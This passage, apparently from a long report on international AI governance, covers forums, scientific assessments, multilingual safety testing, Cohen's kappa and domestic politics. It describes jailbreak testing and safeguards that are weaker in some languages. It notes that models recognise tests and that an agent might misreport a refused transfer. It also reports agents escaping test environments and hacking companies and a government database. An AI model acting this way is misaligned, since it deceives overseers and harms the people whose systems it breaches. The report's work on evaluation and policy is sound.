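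Countries can take part in more than one of these venues. El Salvador and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue and Costa Rica's minister helped lead its safety discussion. Guterres also spoke at the Shanghai conference, where he thanked China for bringing participants together in a spirit of partnership (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*).

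Competition between venues has some benefits. If one government blocks a proposal at the UN, its supporters can try a regional body, and a small state that several powers are courting may get better terms. But powerful participants can also take each subject to whichever venue suits them. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch in July, has about 44 members, including several heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. It first met the day after the Global Dialogue ended. Its priority, helping the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, is worthwhile, but executives who can work on that with heads of state have less reason to attend a public discussion of liability.

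Small states bear a heavy burden when venues multiply. If a ministry sends two officials to six meetings a year, and each meeting takes each official 12 working days, including preparation, travel and a report afterwards, the total is 144 working days a year.

- Staff time: 2 officials × 6 meetings × 12 days = 144 working days
- Share of a full-time post of 220 days: about 65 percent
- Staff cost at $100,000 a year: about $65,000
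- Travel at $4,000 a trip: 12 × $4,000 = $48,000
- Total: about $113,000 a year

These figures are invented, but at the salaries in the earlier example of a regional testing centre, the total would pay for one more member of the incident response team. The meetings are worth it only if they bring the ministry something of similar value, such as access to logs or a fault report from another country.

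Holding several meetings in one city in the same week saves on flights, though officials then have to miss some sessions. Neighbouring states could divide the sessions between them. One Caribbean official could cover the safety discussion for fifteen governments while another covered human rights, and each could write two pages for the whole group. The governments would have to trust one another's notes, and the arrangement would not work for a negotiation in which their interests differed.

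The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may be unusually good value for small states, since many already have diplomats in the city. One of the new co-chairs is Mutryce Agatha Williams, the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, according to the United Nations. The other is South Korea's ambassador, Jihoon Cha.

More is also at stake in New York than in Geneva. The UN General Assembly resolution requires the two co-chairs to consult governments and seek agreement on priority areas for AI governance, which will inform a wider UN review of digital policy. The Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue continues. Other stakeholders can contribute, but the agreement will be among governments, so campaigners who want particular wording will need a state to propose it. The five coalitions have asked the co-chairs to use the Nairobi forum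 to consult people on the agenda. If the fifteen states want bank logs on the agenda, they should have a one-page proposal ready by the time of that forum.

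## Building shared understanding

Delegates at a forum can agree to the same text but understand it quite differently. They may agree on words, facts, priorities or action, and agreement on one of these can hide a dispute about another.

### Words, facts, priorities and action

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is a good test case because almost every government has accepted it. No UN member objected when the General Assembly adopted the American-drafted resolution on it in March 2024, and the Global Dialogue used it as the name of its safety theme. The table shows an invented case in which two health ministries that have endorsed the phrase must decide about a hospital dosing system.

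| Level | What the ministries agree on | What they may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A "safe" system rarely recommends a dangerous dose | How often this one does |
| Facts | It does so for 1 in 1,000 patients who speak creole | Whether fixing that matters more than opening another clinic |
| Priorities | The fix comes first | Who pays, and whether hospitals switch the system off in the meantime |
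| Action | Hospitals switch it off until the supplier passes a new test | Very little, though hospitals may not comply |

In the resolution, governments described such systems as reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, protective of privacy and respectful of human rights, among other qualities, but did not rank them. A ministry that cares mostly about privacy and one that cares mostly about reliability could therefore both support the text. They would discover their disagreement only when the supplier asked for patients' records to correct the dosing errors.

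A change of wording is hard to interpret for the same reason. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 kept "secure and trusted" and dropped "safe". Some of its endorsers may have cared less about safety than they did in 2023, while others probably just accepted the host's draft.

Countries don't have to settle the levels in order. Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the principle behind the decision. Similarly, one government might join an incident hotline to protect its banks and another to protect its patients. The arrangement works until an incident involves only one of those concerns, such as a fault that harms patients but not banks.

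### From a common question to a public statement

Suppose the fifteen small states that wanted logs from AI developers now want to warn one another about AI incidents. They could build a shared understanding in five steps.

1. They choose a common question that has an answer, such as which incidents a country should report to the others within a day. "How can we make AI safe?" would produce fifteen speeches.
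2. They get evidence from a source they all trust, or at least one that none of them controls. If a supplier provided the list of past incidents, delegates would argue about what it had left out.
3. They agree on a vocabulary. Some delegates may count a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time as an incident, and others may not.
4. They do an exercise together, such as classifying real cases or testing the same model. Everyone has to give an answer, so differences come out that a polite discussion would have hidden.
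5. Each state declares publicly which incidents it will report and which it won't. Every regulator then knows what the others accept, and knows that the others know it too.

The exercise is the easiest step to skip because it takes preparation and may embarrass someone. Forums also tend to replace the fifth step with a single declaration for the whole group, which hides who accepts what. Fifteen short statements with reservations would be more useful, though less elegant.

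#### Why experts matter

*Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, is the standard account of how experts influence international policy. Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, tests for whether a claim is valid, and a policy goal.

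When leaders face a problem they don't understand, they turn to an epistemic community, a network of experts who define the problem and narrow down the options. If members of the community gain influence in several governments, those governments' policies converge. Haas's *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989) found that the countries where ecologists and marine scientists gained access to decision-makers became the strongest supporters of the plan to clean up the Mediterranean.

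The main criticism of this account is that it separates knowledge from politics too neatly. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), a study of the negotiations to protect the ozone layer, Karen Litfin argued that the same science could support different policies, depending largely on who framed it for politicians and on the political circumstances at the time.

AI specialists only partly fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They disagree about whether advanced systems are likely to escape human control, so they lack shared beliefs about causes on that subject. They agree much more on how to run a good test. A forum can therefore expect more help from them with testing methods than with judging how serious the risk is.

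#### Why a public statement matters

The fifth step creates something close to what philosophers and economists call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. David Lewis developed the idea in *Convention* (1969), and Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A bank regulator that reports an incident gains 20 points if a neighbouring regulator also reports its incidents, because each learns from the other. It loses 10 if the neighbour stays silent, because its own banks then look unusually unsafe. Staying silent scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the neighbour reports:

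- Expected value of reporting: 20*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 10
- Reporting is worthwhile if *p* is above one-third

Both regulators may privately favour reporting and still say nothing, because each doubts the other's support. A public commitment can raise *p* above one-third without changing anyone's opinion of reporting. But if only four of the fifteen states commit, the others learn that support is weak, so a convener should find out privately how many will commit before asking them in public.

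Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same prior beliefs must have the same estimate of a probability if their estimates are common knowledge between them. AI researchers have published very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and they know each other's figures. If they are reasoning well, they must have started from different prior beliefs, and participants in a forum would learn more by asking about those beliefs than by averaging the estimates.

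For officials who have heard one another's commitments in the same room, the first two or three layers of beliefs about one another's beliefs are probably enough. Full common knowledge requires an endless series of such layers, and the usual objection is that nobody can hold them all. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who confirm a message, then confirm the confirmation, and so on, while any email might get lost. In theory, they never reach common knowledge and never risk acting together, however many emails arrive. Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave this way.

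### Two scientific assessments of AI

Two international assessments could provide the evidence in the second step. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments asked for at Bletchley Park and whose second edition came out in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The other is the July preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

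| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | Britain commissioned it; Yoshua Bengio leads a team of over 30 writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The General Assembly appointed 40 members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who controls the text | The chair and writers | The members |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
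| Time taken | About a year | About three months from the first meeting |
| How it records disagreement | In the text, often with the assumption that divides experts | Mostly through a list of evidence gaps and a note that members broadly agree |

States have influence over the Safety Report and the UN panel but no veto. The report's advisers come from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN, and give only technical feedback. China nominated an adviser and the United States did not, although many of the report's writers work at American universities. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call for the panel drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

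#### What they found

Both groups of scientists describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but those that wait for proof may act too late to prevent harm. Both also warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result weaker evidence that a model is safe.

The two reports differ in emphasis on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas. The UN panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. These findings are compatible, since the first concerns what AI systems can do and the second concerns methods for restraining them. But a minister who read only one report might be much more or less alarmed than a colleague who read the other.

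The UN panel covers more of the harms that a health ministry would encounter first. It cites a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which "smallpox" became "syphilis" and a sentence telling patients they had received intravenous antibiotics said "intravenous insecticides" instead. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), but the panel published a brief on capacity-building in November.

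Governments should give agreement between the two reports less weight than agreement between independent sources. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for the statement that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

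#### How they deal with disagreement

The Safety Report is most helpful where it explains what a dispute depends on. Economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs, for example, partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. A finance ministry can watch for evidence on that point.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also reports conflicting evidence in places. For example, it reports that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. But it doesn't show where its own members disagree. In its disclaimer, the panel refers to "a broad consensus" and says that nobody is expected to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell how many of its 40 members objected to a finding.

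#### Objections to each

The second Safety Report is narrower than the first, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, so governments that are mainly worried about present harms will find less in it. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* places its partly British secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. The contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that AI is better understood as a normal technology. This suggests that Bengio, who has long warned of catastrophe, did not just choose people who agree with him, as some readers may suspect.

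Keeping up with the speed of AI progress is a harder problem. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report is too slow, and they published an interim update. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, a rate equivalent to three- to eightfold growth in a year. The finding that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control rests on evidence from before December 2025, so a forum should not present it as describing today's models.

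Critics of the UN panel have focused on its independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They found no published declarations of members' interests. They object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't reflect opposition to having one.

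The UN requires members to disclose their interests, but it doesn't publish the declarations, so outsiders can't check them. It would take almost no effort to publish them, along with a short note from any member who disagreed with a finding. The notes would also give delegates a better idea of where the science is unsettled.

*Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel*, by the human rights group Manushya Foundation, argues that the panel should be less neutral. It calls the panel redundant, given the work of UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, and accuses it of avoiding the question of who owns AI. The panel did report that private firms produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025. Whether governments should act on this depends on their priorities, and the General Assembly barred the panel from prescribing policy. If the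 panel ignored that limit, it would probably lose the support of some of the governments it is supposed to inform.

### What the UN climate panel could and could not settle

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, and its record gives some idea of what an AI panel can achieve. It has been most successful at getting governments to agree on facts. In 2021, for example, they approved its statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet.

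Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which Tucker and colleagues call the most serious problem for its independence. But this procedure also makes the findings close to common knowledge, because no government can easily claim later that it never accepted them. The AI panel's text is freer from political interference but easier for governments to ignore.

Accepting the facts about climate change did not settle what to do about it, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between the IPCC's first report in 1990 and 2021. In *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014), Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who had worked on the IPCC's 2014 report, described one source of disagreement. Governments removed figures from the report's summary that grouped countries by income, because the groupings affected the argument over who should cut emissions.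 An AI panel would probably face similar trouble if it had to rank countries or companies by their responsibility for a risk. Deciding who is responsible is a matter for politicians and for public deliberation within each country.

Consensus can also hide the worst possibilities. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's search for agreement had drawn attention away from severe but uncertain outcomes, such as a rapid loss of polar ice. Loss of control over AI is also a severe but uncertain risk. If a panel reports only what nearly all its members accept, readers may assume that the risks it leaves out are small.

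Readers can misunderstand even carefully chosen words. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 percent. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested such phrases on people in 24 countries and found that readers typically took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, and scientists assessing AI could do the same wherever they have numbers.

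### The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

A health ministry needs someone to test whether a particular model is safe in the ministry's own language, because it can't learn this from scientific reports. Two competent testers may get different results. The network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, exists largely to find out why and to make such tests comparable.

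The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first, a November 2024 pilot, tested a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The published participant lists for the other two include every member except the United States, which remains active in the network and hosted its December 2025 meeting in San Diego. Members are government bodies as well as experts, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says its AI centre will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

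#### Testing two models in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. The institutes started with 699 English prompts, some of them harmless, about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and had native speakers check the results.

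Singapore's institute then put the prompts to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Each institute also had people check the answers in one to three languages. Where a person and the judging model disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, including widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese. Results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest and protection of intellectual property strongest. In Kiswahili, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions, which a simple count of warnings would have missed.

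How much of this could be luck? If a model gives acceptable answers about 80 percent of the time, chance could easily separate two languages by:

- All 699 prompts: 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 699) ≈ 4 percentage points
- The 100 prompts on violent crime: 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 11 percentage points

A 10-point gap is therefore probably real overall, but might not be for violent crime alone. The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, which is only roughly accurate when the prompts are translations of each other.

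It also leaves out differences between the people who checked the answers. If the Japanese checkers were stricter than the Kenyan ones, a model would look less safe in Japanese than in Kiswahili even if it behaved identically in both. Most languages had few checkers, and some checkers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The results are better evidence that safeguards vary by language than they are for a ranking of the ten languages. They cannot help a ministry choose between the two models, because the institutes did not reveal which model got which score.

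#### What the institutes learned about comparing tests

The institutes' main aim was to improve their methods. They concluded that a literal translation is not enough. An English name left in a Telugu prompt, for instance, gives the model a mix of languages that few real users would type. The institutes also had to add a "not applicable" label during the exercise, for answers that fitted neither verdict.

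Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests with the same settings on slightly different computer systems, to see whether the set-up changed the results. Repeated runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough that the institutes used a single run for each language, though they recommend several in future.

By the end of 2025 the members had agreed on eight general points, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, report enough detail for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures. The same document lists five questions that the members and AI companies had not settled, including how much testers should reveal about methods that could help someone misuse a model. It is a good example for any forum's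 outcome document because it records disagreement as plainly as agreement.

The members made some progress on the open questions. According to AISI, by July 2026 the Canadian institute had published a paper on what testers should share, the French institute had published one on what to test when money is short, and Singapore's institute had published one on testing whole systems. The network's first guide to good practice also covers the settings and scoring rules that testers need to match before they compare results.

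#### Testing agents, and who ran the tests

The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the set-up, in which the agent could choose from a set of tools and had to plan before using one and reflect afterwards. Judging models then received the agent's final answer and a record of everything it had done. The record matters because an agent could tell a bank customer that it had refused a suspicious transfer after already sending the money. The institutes tested in English and eight other languages, adding Hindi and leaving out Cantonese and Malay.

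*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from checking answers to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff are credited as co-authors, but there is no record of them running a model. In the third exercise, the European Union's AI Office did the reverse, running cybersecurity tests that others had designed.

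Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap". In twelve African testing projects, they found that researchers who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding or access to models achieved partial independence at most. The documents don't show whether Kenya could have run the tests by itself. Still, a country that takes part in a joint test should ask to repeat part of it at home, as Australia and Japan did. That would show whether its officials have learned to test a model or only to supply translations.

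Neither the second nor the third exercise included a Caribbean creole, so a health ministry in Barbados can use the method but would have to produce its own results.

### Checking whether officials understand one another

A forum can check whether a meeting built shared understanding by having officials classify the same 20 incidents before and after it, without consulting one another. For each incident, they choose between "report to the other countries within a day" and "deal with it at home". This is a better check than asking participants whether they found the meeting useful, as forums often do.

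Suppose two ministries agree on 14 of the 20 after the meeting. That sounds good, but they would agree on some by chance. If each marks half the incidents for reporting at random, they will both choose "report" a quarter of the time and both choose "deal with it at home" another quarter, so chance alone would give agreement on 10. Jacob Cohen, an American psychologist, proposed a correction for this in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), now known as Cohen's kappa:

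κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

- Observed agreement: 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7
- Chance agreement: 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5
- κ = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These ministries achieved 40 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

With only 20 incidents, the score is very uncertain. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ (20 × 0.5²)) ≈ 0.2, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. If the ministries had agreed on 12 incidents before the meeting, kappa would have risen from 0.2 to 0.4, but that rise could easily be due to chance. With 200 incidents, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.13 either way, but few officials would go through that many. Pooling results from many pairs of ministries is more practical.

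Kappa also depends on the mix of incidents. If both ministries mark 90 percent of them as minor, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and agreeing on 18 of 20 gives a kappa of only about 0.44. An organiser should therefore include plenty of borderline cases, and add some new ones after the meeting in case officials simply remember the answers discussed there.

Correcting for chance agreement would also help with joint tests. Vij and colleagues measured how often the judging model and the human checkers disagreed, but did not make this correction. If people accept 80 percent of a model's answers, a judge that accepted every answer would disagree with them only 20 percent of the time, yet its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) would be 0.

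A high kappa doesn't show that the ministries are right, since they may share the same mistake. It also doesn't show that they will report anything, or that each knows the other agrees. The organiser can let them know they agree by showing everyone the results.

The six incidents the ministries disagreed on are probably worth more discussion than the score. If one ministry doesn't count a near miss as an incident, the two can settle the definition in an afternoon. If they disagree about whether AI caused the fault, they need the logs. If one ministry accepts that an incident is serious but doesn't want to embarrass a supplier it depends on, a better definition won't help, and its minister will have to decide.

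## Building political interest at home

Delegates at a forum may agree on what counts as an AI incident, but ministers and legislators at home decide whether anyone has to report one. A health minister who fears embarrassing a supplier will probably require reports only if people with some influence, such as cabinet colleagues or a nurses' union, want them, and few of those people will have attended the forum.

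In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiators as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who have to approve the result. Most texts from AI forums need no formal approval, so people at home can block them by not acting on them.

### From a returning delegate to local groups

Suppose a bank regulator comes home with a procedure for getting logs from AI developers within a day of an attack. The table shows one route the procedure could take.

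| Step | What has to happen | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate to ministry | The regulator asks the finance minister for a decision in writing | A senior official who files the report unread, or a rival ministry that claims the subject |
| Ministry to cabinet | The minister asks for a law and some money | The budget office, the attorney general, or a supplier with a friend in cabinet |
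| Cabinet to parliament | Legislators debate the bill and pass it | A committee chair who gives it no time, or party managers who want other bills first |
| Parliament to press | Reporters explain what an attack would mean for savers | An editor who finds the subject dull, or officials who keep past incidents secret |
| Press to local groups | A consumer group or a union asks candidates where they stand | Group leaders with more urgent business, or a government that restricts protest |

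Hardly any of these people would need to oppose the procedure openly. A committee chair who leaves the bill off the agenda for a year has much the same effect as one who votes against it, and attracts less attention. Local groups matter because they can make delay uncomfortable, for instance by asking the chair every month when the debate will happen.

The regulator doesn't have to follow this order. If the ministry is unlikely to act on the report, talking to the consumer group first may be better, provided the regulator's terms of employment allow it. In a small state, the regulator may already know the editor, the committee chair and the union leader, but one hostile minister may know them all too.

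### Concern, salience and organised demand

**Concern** means people say they worry about AI when asked. **Salience** means they rank it high among the problems they want politicians to deal with. **Organised demand** means they act on it together, for example by lobbying a legislator or refusing to work with a system they consider unsafe. Politicians can usually ignore concern and can sometimes ignore salience.

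American polls show that people can worry about AI without making it a top issue when they vote. In June 2026, 52 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center (2026). But EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which Americans preparing to vote in November put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), an analysis for the polling company Gallup, ranks the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran highest.

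For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff named the three issues they expected to matter most to voters. Inflation and living costs were on 93 percent of the lists, and AI or data centres were on 6 percent. The Future of Life Institute argues that lawmakers underestimate how worried their constituents are about AI. That may be true, but the staff were predicting voters' priorities, not their level of worry, and they seem to have done so fairly well.

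Americans do object to AI data centres near their homes. EconoTimes mentions a separate poll in which 72 percent opposed one in their own community. This is still only an opinion, but it is easier to organise around a building site than around loss of control over a frontier model, because only the site gives people a place, a date and an official to complain to. Supporters of a law on logs could look for a similar occasion, such as the day a hospital renews its AI contract.

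Many people also seem to expect AI to hurt others rather than themselves. Seven in ten Britons worry about its economic effects, but they worry less about their own jobs, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*. In French-speaking Switzerland, 59 percent of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned about job losses, while 34 percent thought AI was likely to replace or transform their own job within five years.

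Campaigners can choose messages about risks that feel more immediate to people, but doing so may change the campaign's aims. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaign about children and chatbots might win a good law on chatbots that does nothing to protect a bank under attack. It might also teach a parents' association how to lobby a ministry, which would be useful later.

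A small state can measure public interest in AI with three questions in one survey. It should ask people to name the country's most important problems before mentioning AI, then whether AI worries them, and finally what they have done about it in the past year. A random sample of 600 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If 60 percent are worried, 3 percent name AI unprompted and almost nobody has done anything about it, the public would accept government action on AI but isn't pressing the minister for it.

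### Did the public move in 2026, or only its leaders?

By Gill's count, 135 leaders raised AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) gives a UN figure of 128 out of 194 statements, up from five delegations four years earlier. The two counts probably cover slightly different sets of speeches, but in both, about two-thirds of leaders mentioned AI.

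A simple count of speeches that mention AI would not distinguish leaders who want to govern it from those who don't. In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) reports that Guterres asked the UN General Assembly for "responsible pacing" and more safeguards. Less than an hour later, Donald Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and said that the people warning about AI had been wrong about the climate.

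On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. The Council had reason to meet because in July AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Australian prime minister revealed on the day of the meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

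Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They disagreed on many points but all wanted better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Delangue suggested making companies share full agent traces, the records of everything an agent did. The fifteen small states want something similar from developers after an attack on a bank, so their ministers can now quote the head of an AI company in support. But the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the same meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

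Public opinion has not moved in the same way. The share of Americans concerned about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026, but most of that rise came before the 2026 speeches. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that the share had already reached half in a Pew study released in September 2025. Young adults are an exception, and their worry was still climbing in June, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026).

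Elsewhere, concern varies a lot. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that a median of 34 percent of adults were mainly concerned and 16 percent mainly excited. Only Italy matched the United States in the share of adults who were mainly concerned, and the shares were lowest in South Korea (16 percent) and India (19 percent). YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found a split even among the nine rich Western countries it polled.

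An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America are generally more positive about AI than people in Europe and North America. Opinion in Asia and Latin America can still change quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed, while excitement rose by 2 points.

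The best evidence that ordinary people now rank AI high among their concerns is a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June 2026. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many described AI "taking control". But because people were asked about the next five years, those who named AI may still vote on current problems such as food prices. In the same poll, people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most likely to expect AI to improve society.

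Leaders have therefore changed much more than the public, at least in how often they raise the subject. In rich countries, they are catching up with a worry that many voters already had. In much of the global South, a government that brings home a warning about frontier AI from a forum may find that its voters mainly want to know when they'll get access. Public First's poll covered 15 countries, none of them in the Caribbean, so Mottley can't use it to learn whether her own public is more worried about AI or more eager to get it.

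### Ways to involve people who weren't at the forum

#### National and youth branches of the Internet Governance Forum

A country that already has a branch of the Internet Governance Forum can use it instead of starting a new forum. Local volunteers from government, business, universities and civil society typically invite topic proposals, choose a programme and hold a one- or two-day meeting. The bank regulator could propose a one-hour session where a bank, a consumer group and a legislator work through an attack on a local bank. A youth branch could run the same exercise with students, who have many years of voting ahead of them.

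The session is cheap and can happen within months, but the audience tends to be people already interested in the internet. The organisers could instead hold it at a credit union's annual meeting, where the members have money at stake.

#### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly brings together a small group, chosen partly by lot, to learn about a subject and recommend what to do. A deliberative poll uses a larger sample and produces survey results. Its participants take a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then take the survey again.

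In November 2025, 40 people spent four days on AI at a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing to come for all four days. The organisers drew the 40 from that group, adjusting the odds for age, sex, education and politics.

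On the first day, the participants set rules for discussion, heard a lecture on how AI works and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard more experts and sorted their worries into eight groups. On the third day, they cut the groups to five and set objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals and voted on them while an editor changed the wording on a large screen.

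The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. On average, the 39 participants who completed the exit survey reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant shift. They evidently saw no conflict between liking AI more and wanting tighter rules for it. But the survey had no comparison group, so some of the change might have come from that month's news or from participants' enjoyment of the two weekends.

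The assembly's sample and host are also reasons for caution about its results. About 2.5 percent of the people who got a letter volunteered, and the volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, though the draw corrected part of this. The lecturer came from the AI centre that organised the assembly, and one proposal was for long-term funding for AI research, with the university among its examples. Participants rated the university's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel steered. A health ministry that held an assembly on hospital AI should still find a host with nothing to gain from the result.

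A much larger project took place online in the same month. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing material for balance, and some also answered participants' questions. Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, collaborated on the project.

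Participants supported agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. During deliberation, they became more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get a person's approval before completing an action. Stanford's announcement doesn't quantify this shift. The shift would give a bank regulator some support for requiring approval before an agent moves a customer's money.

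The choice of questions limits what such a project can find. The two guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant who thought nobody should release agents yet would have had trouble fitting that view into either. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech driven deliberative projects* therefore examines who commissioned such projects and what remit they set, as well as the results.

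A poll can instead start from a real law. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* tested opinion on Colorado's rules for AI systems that make decisions about people's jobs, housing and healthcare. It compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado with a control group of 67. If opinion on a proposal is evenly split, chance alone could easily separate the groups by:

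- National sample: 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 202 + 0.25 ÷ 273) ≈ 9 percentage points
- Colorado sample: 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 52 + 0.25 ÷ 67) ≈ 18 percentage points

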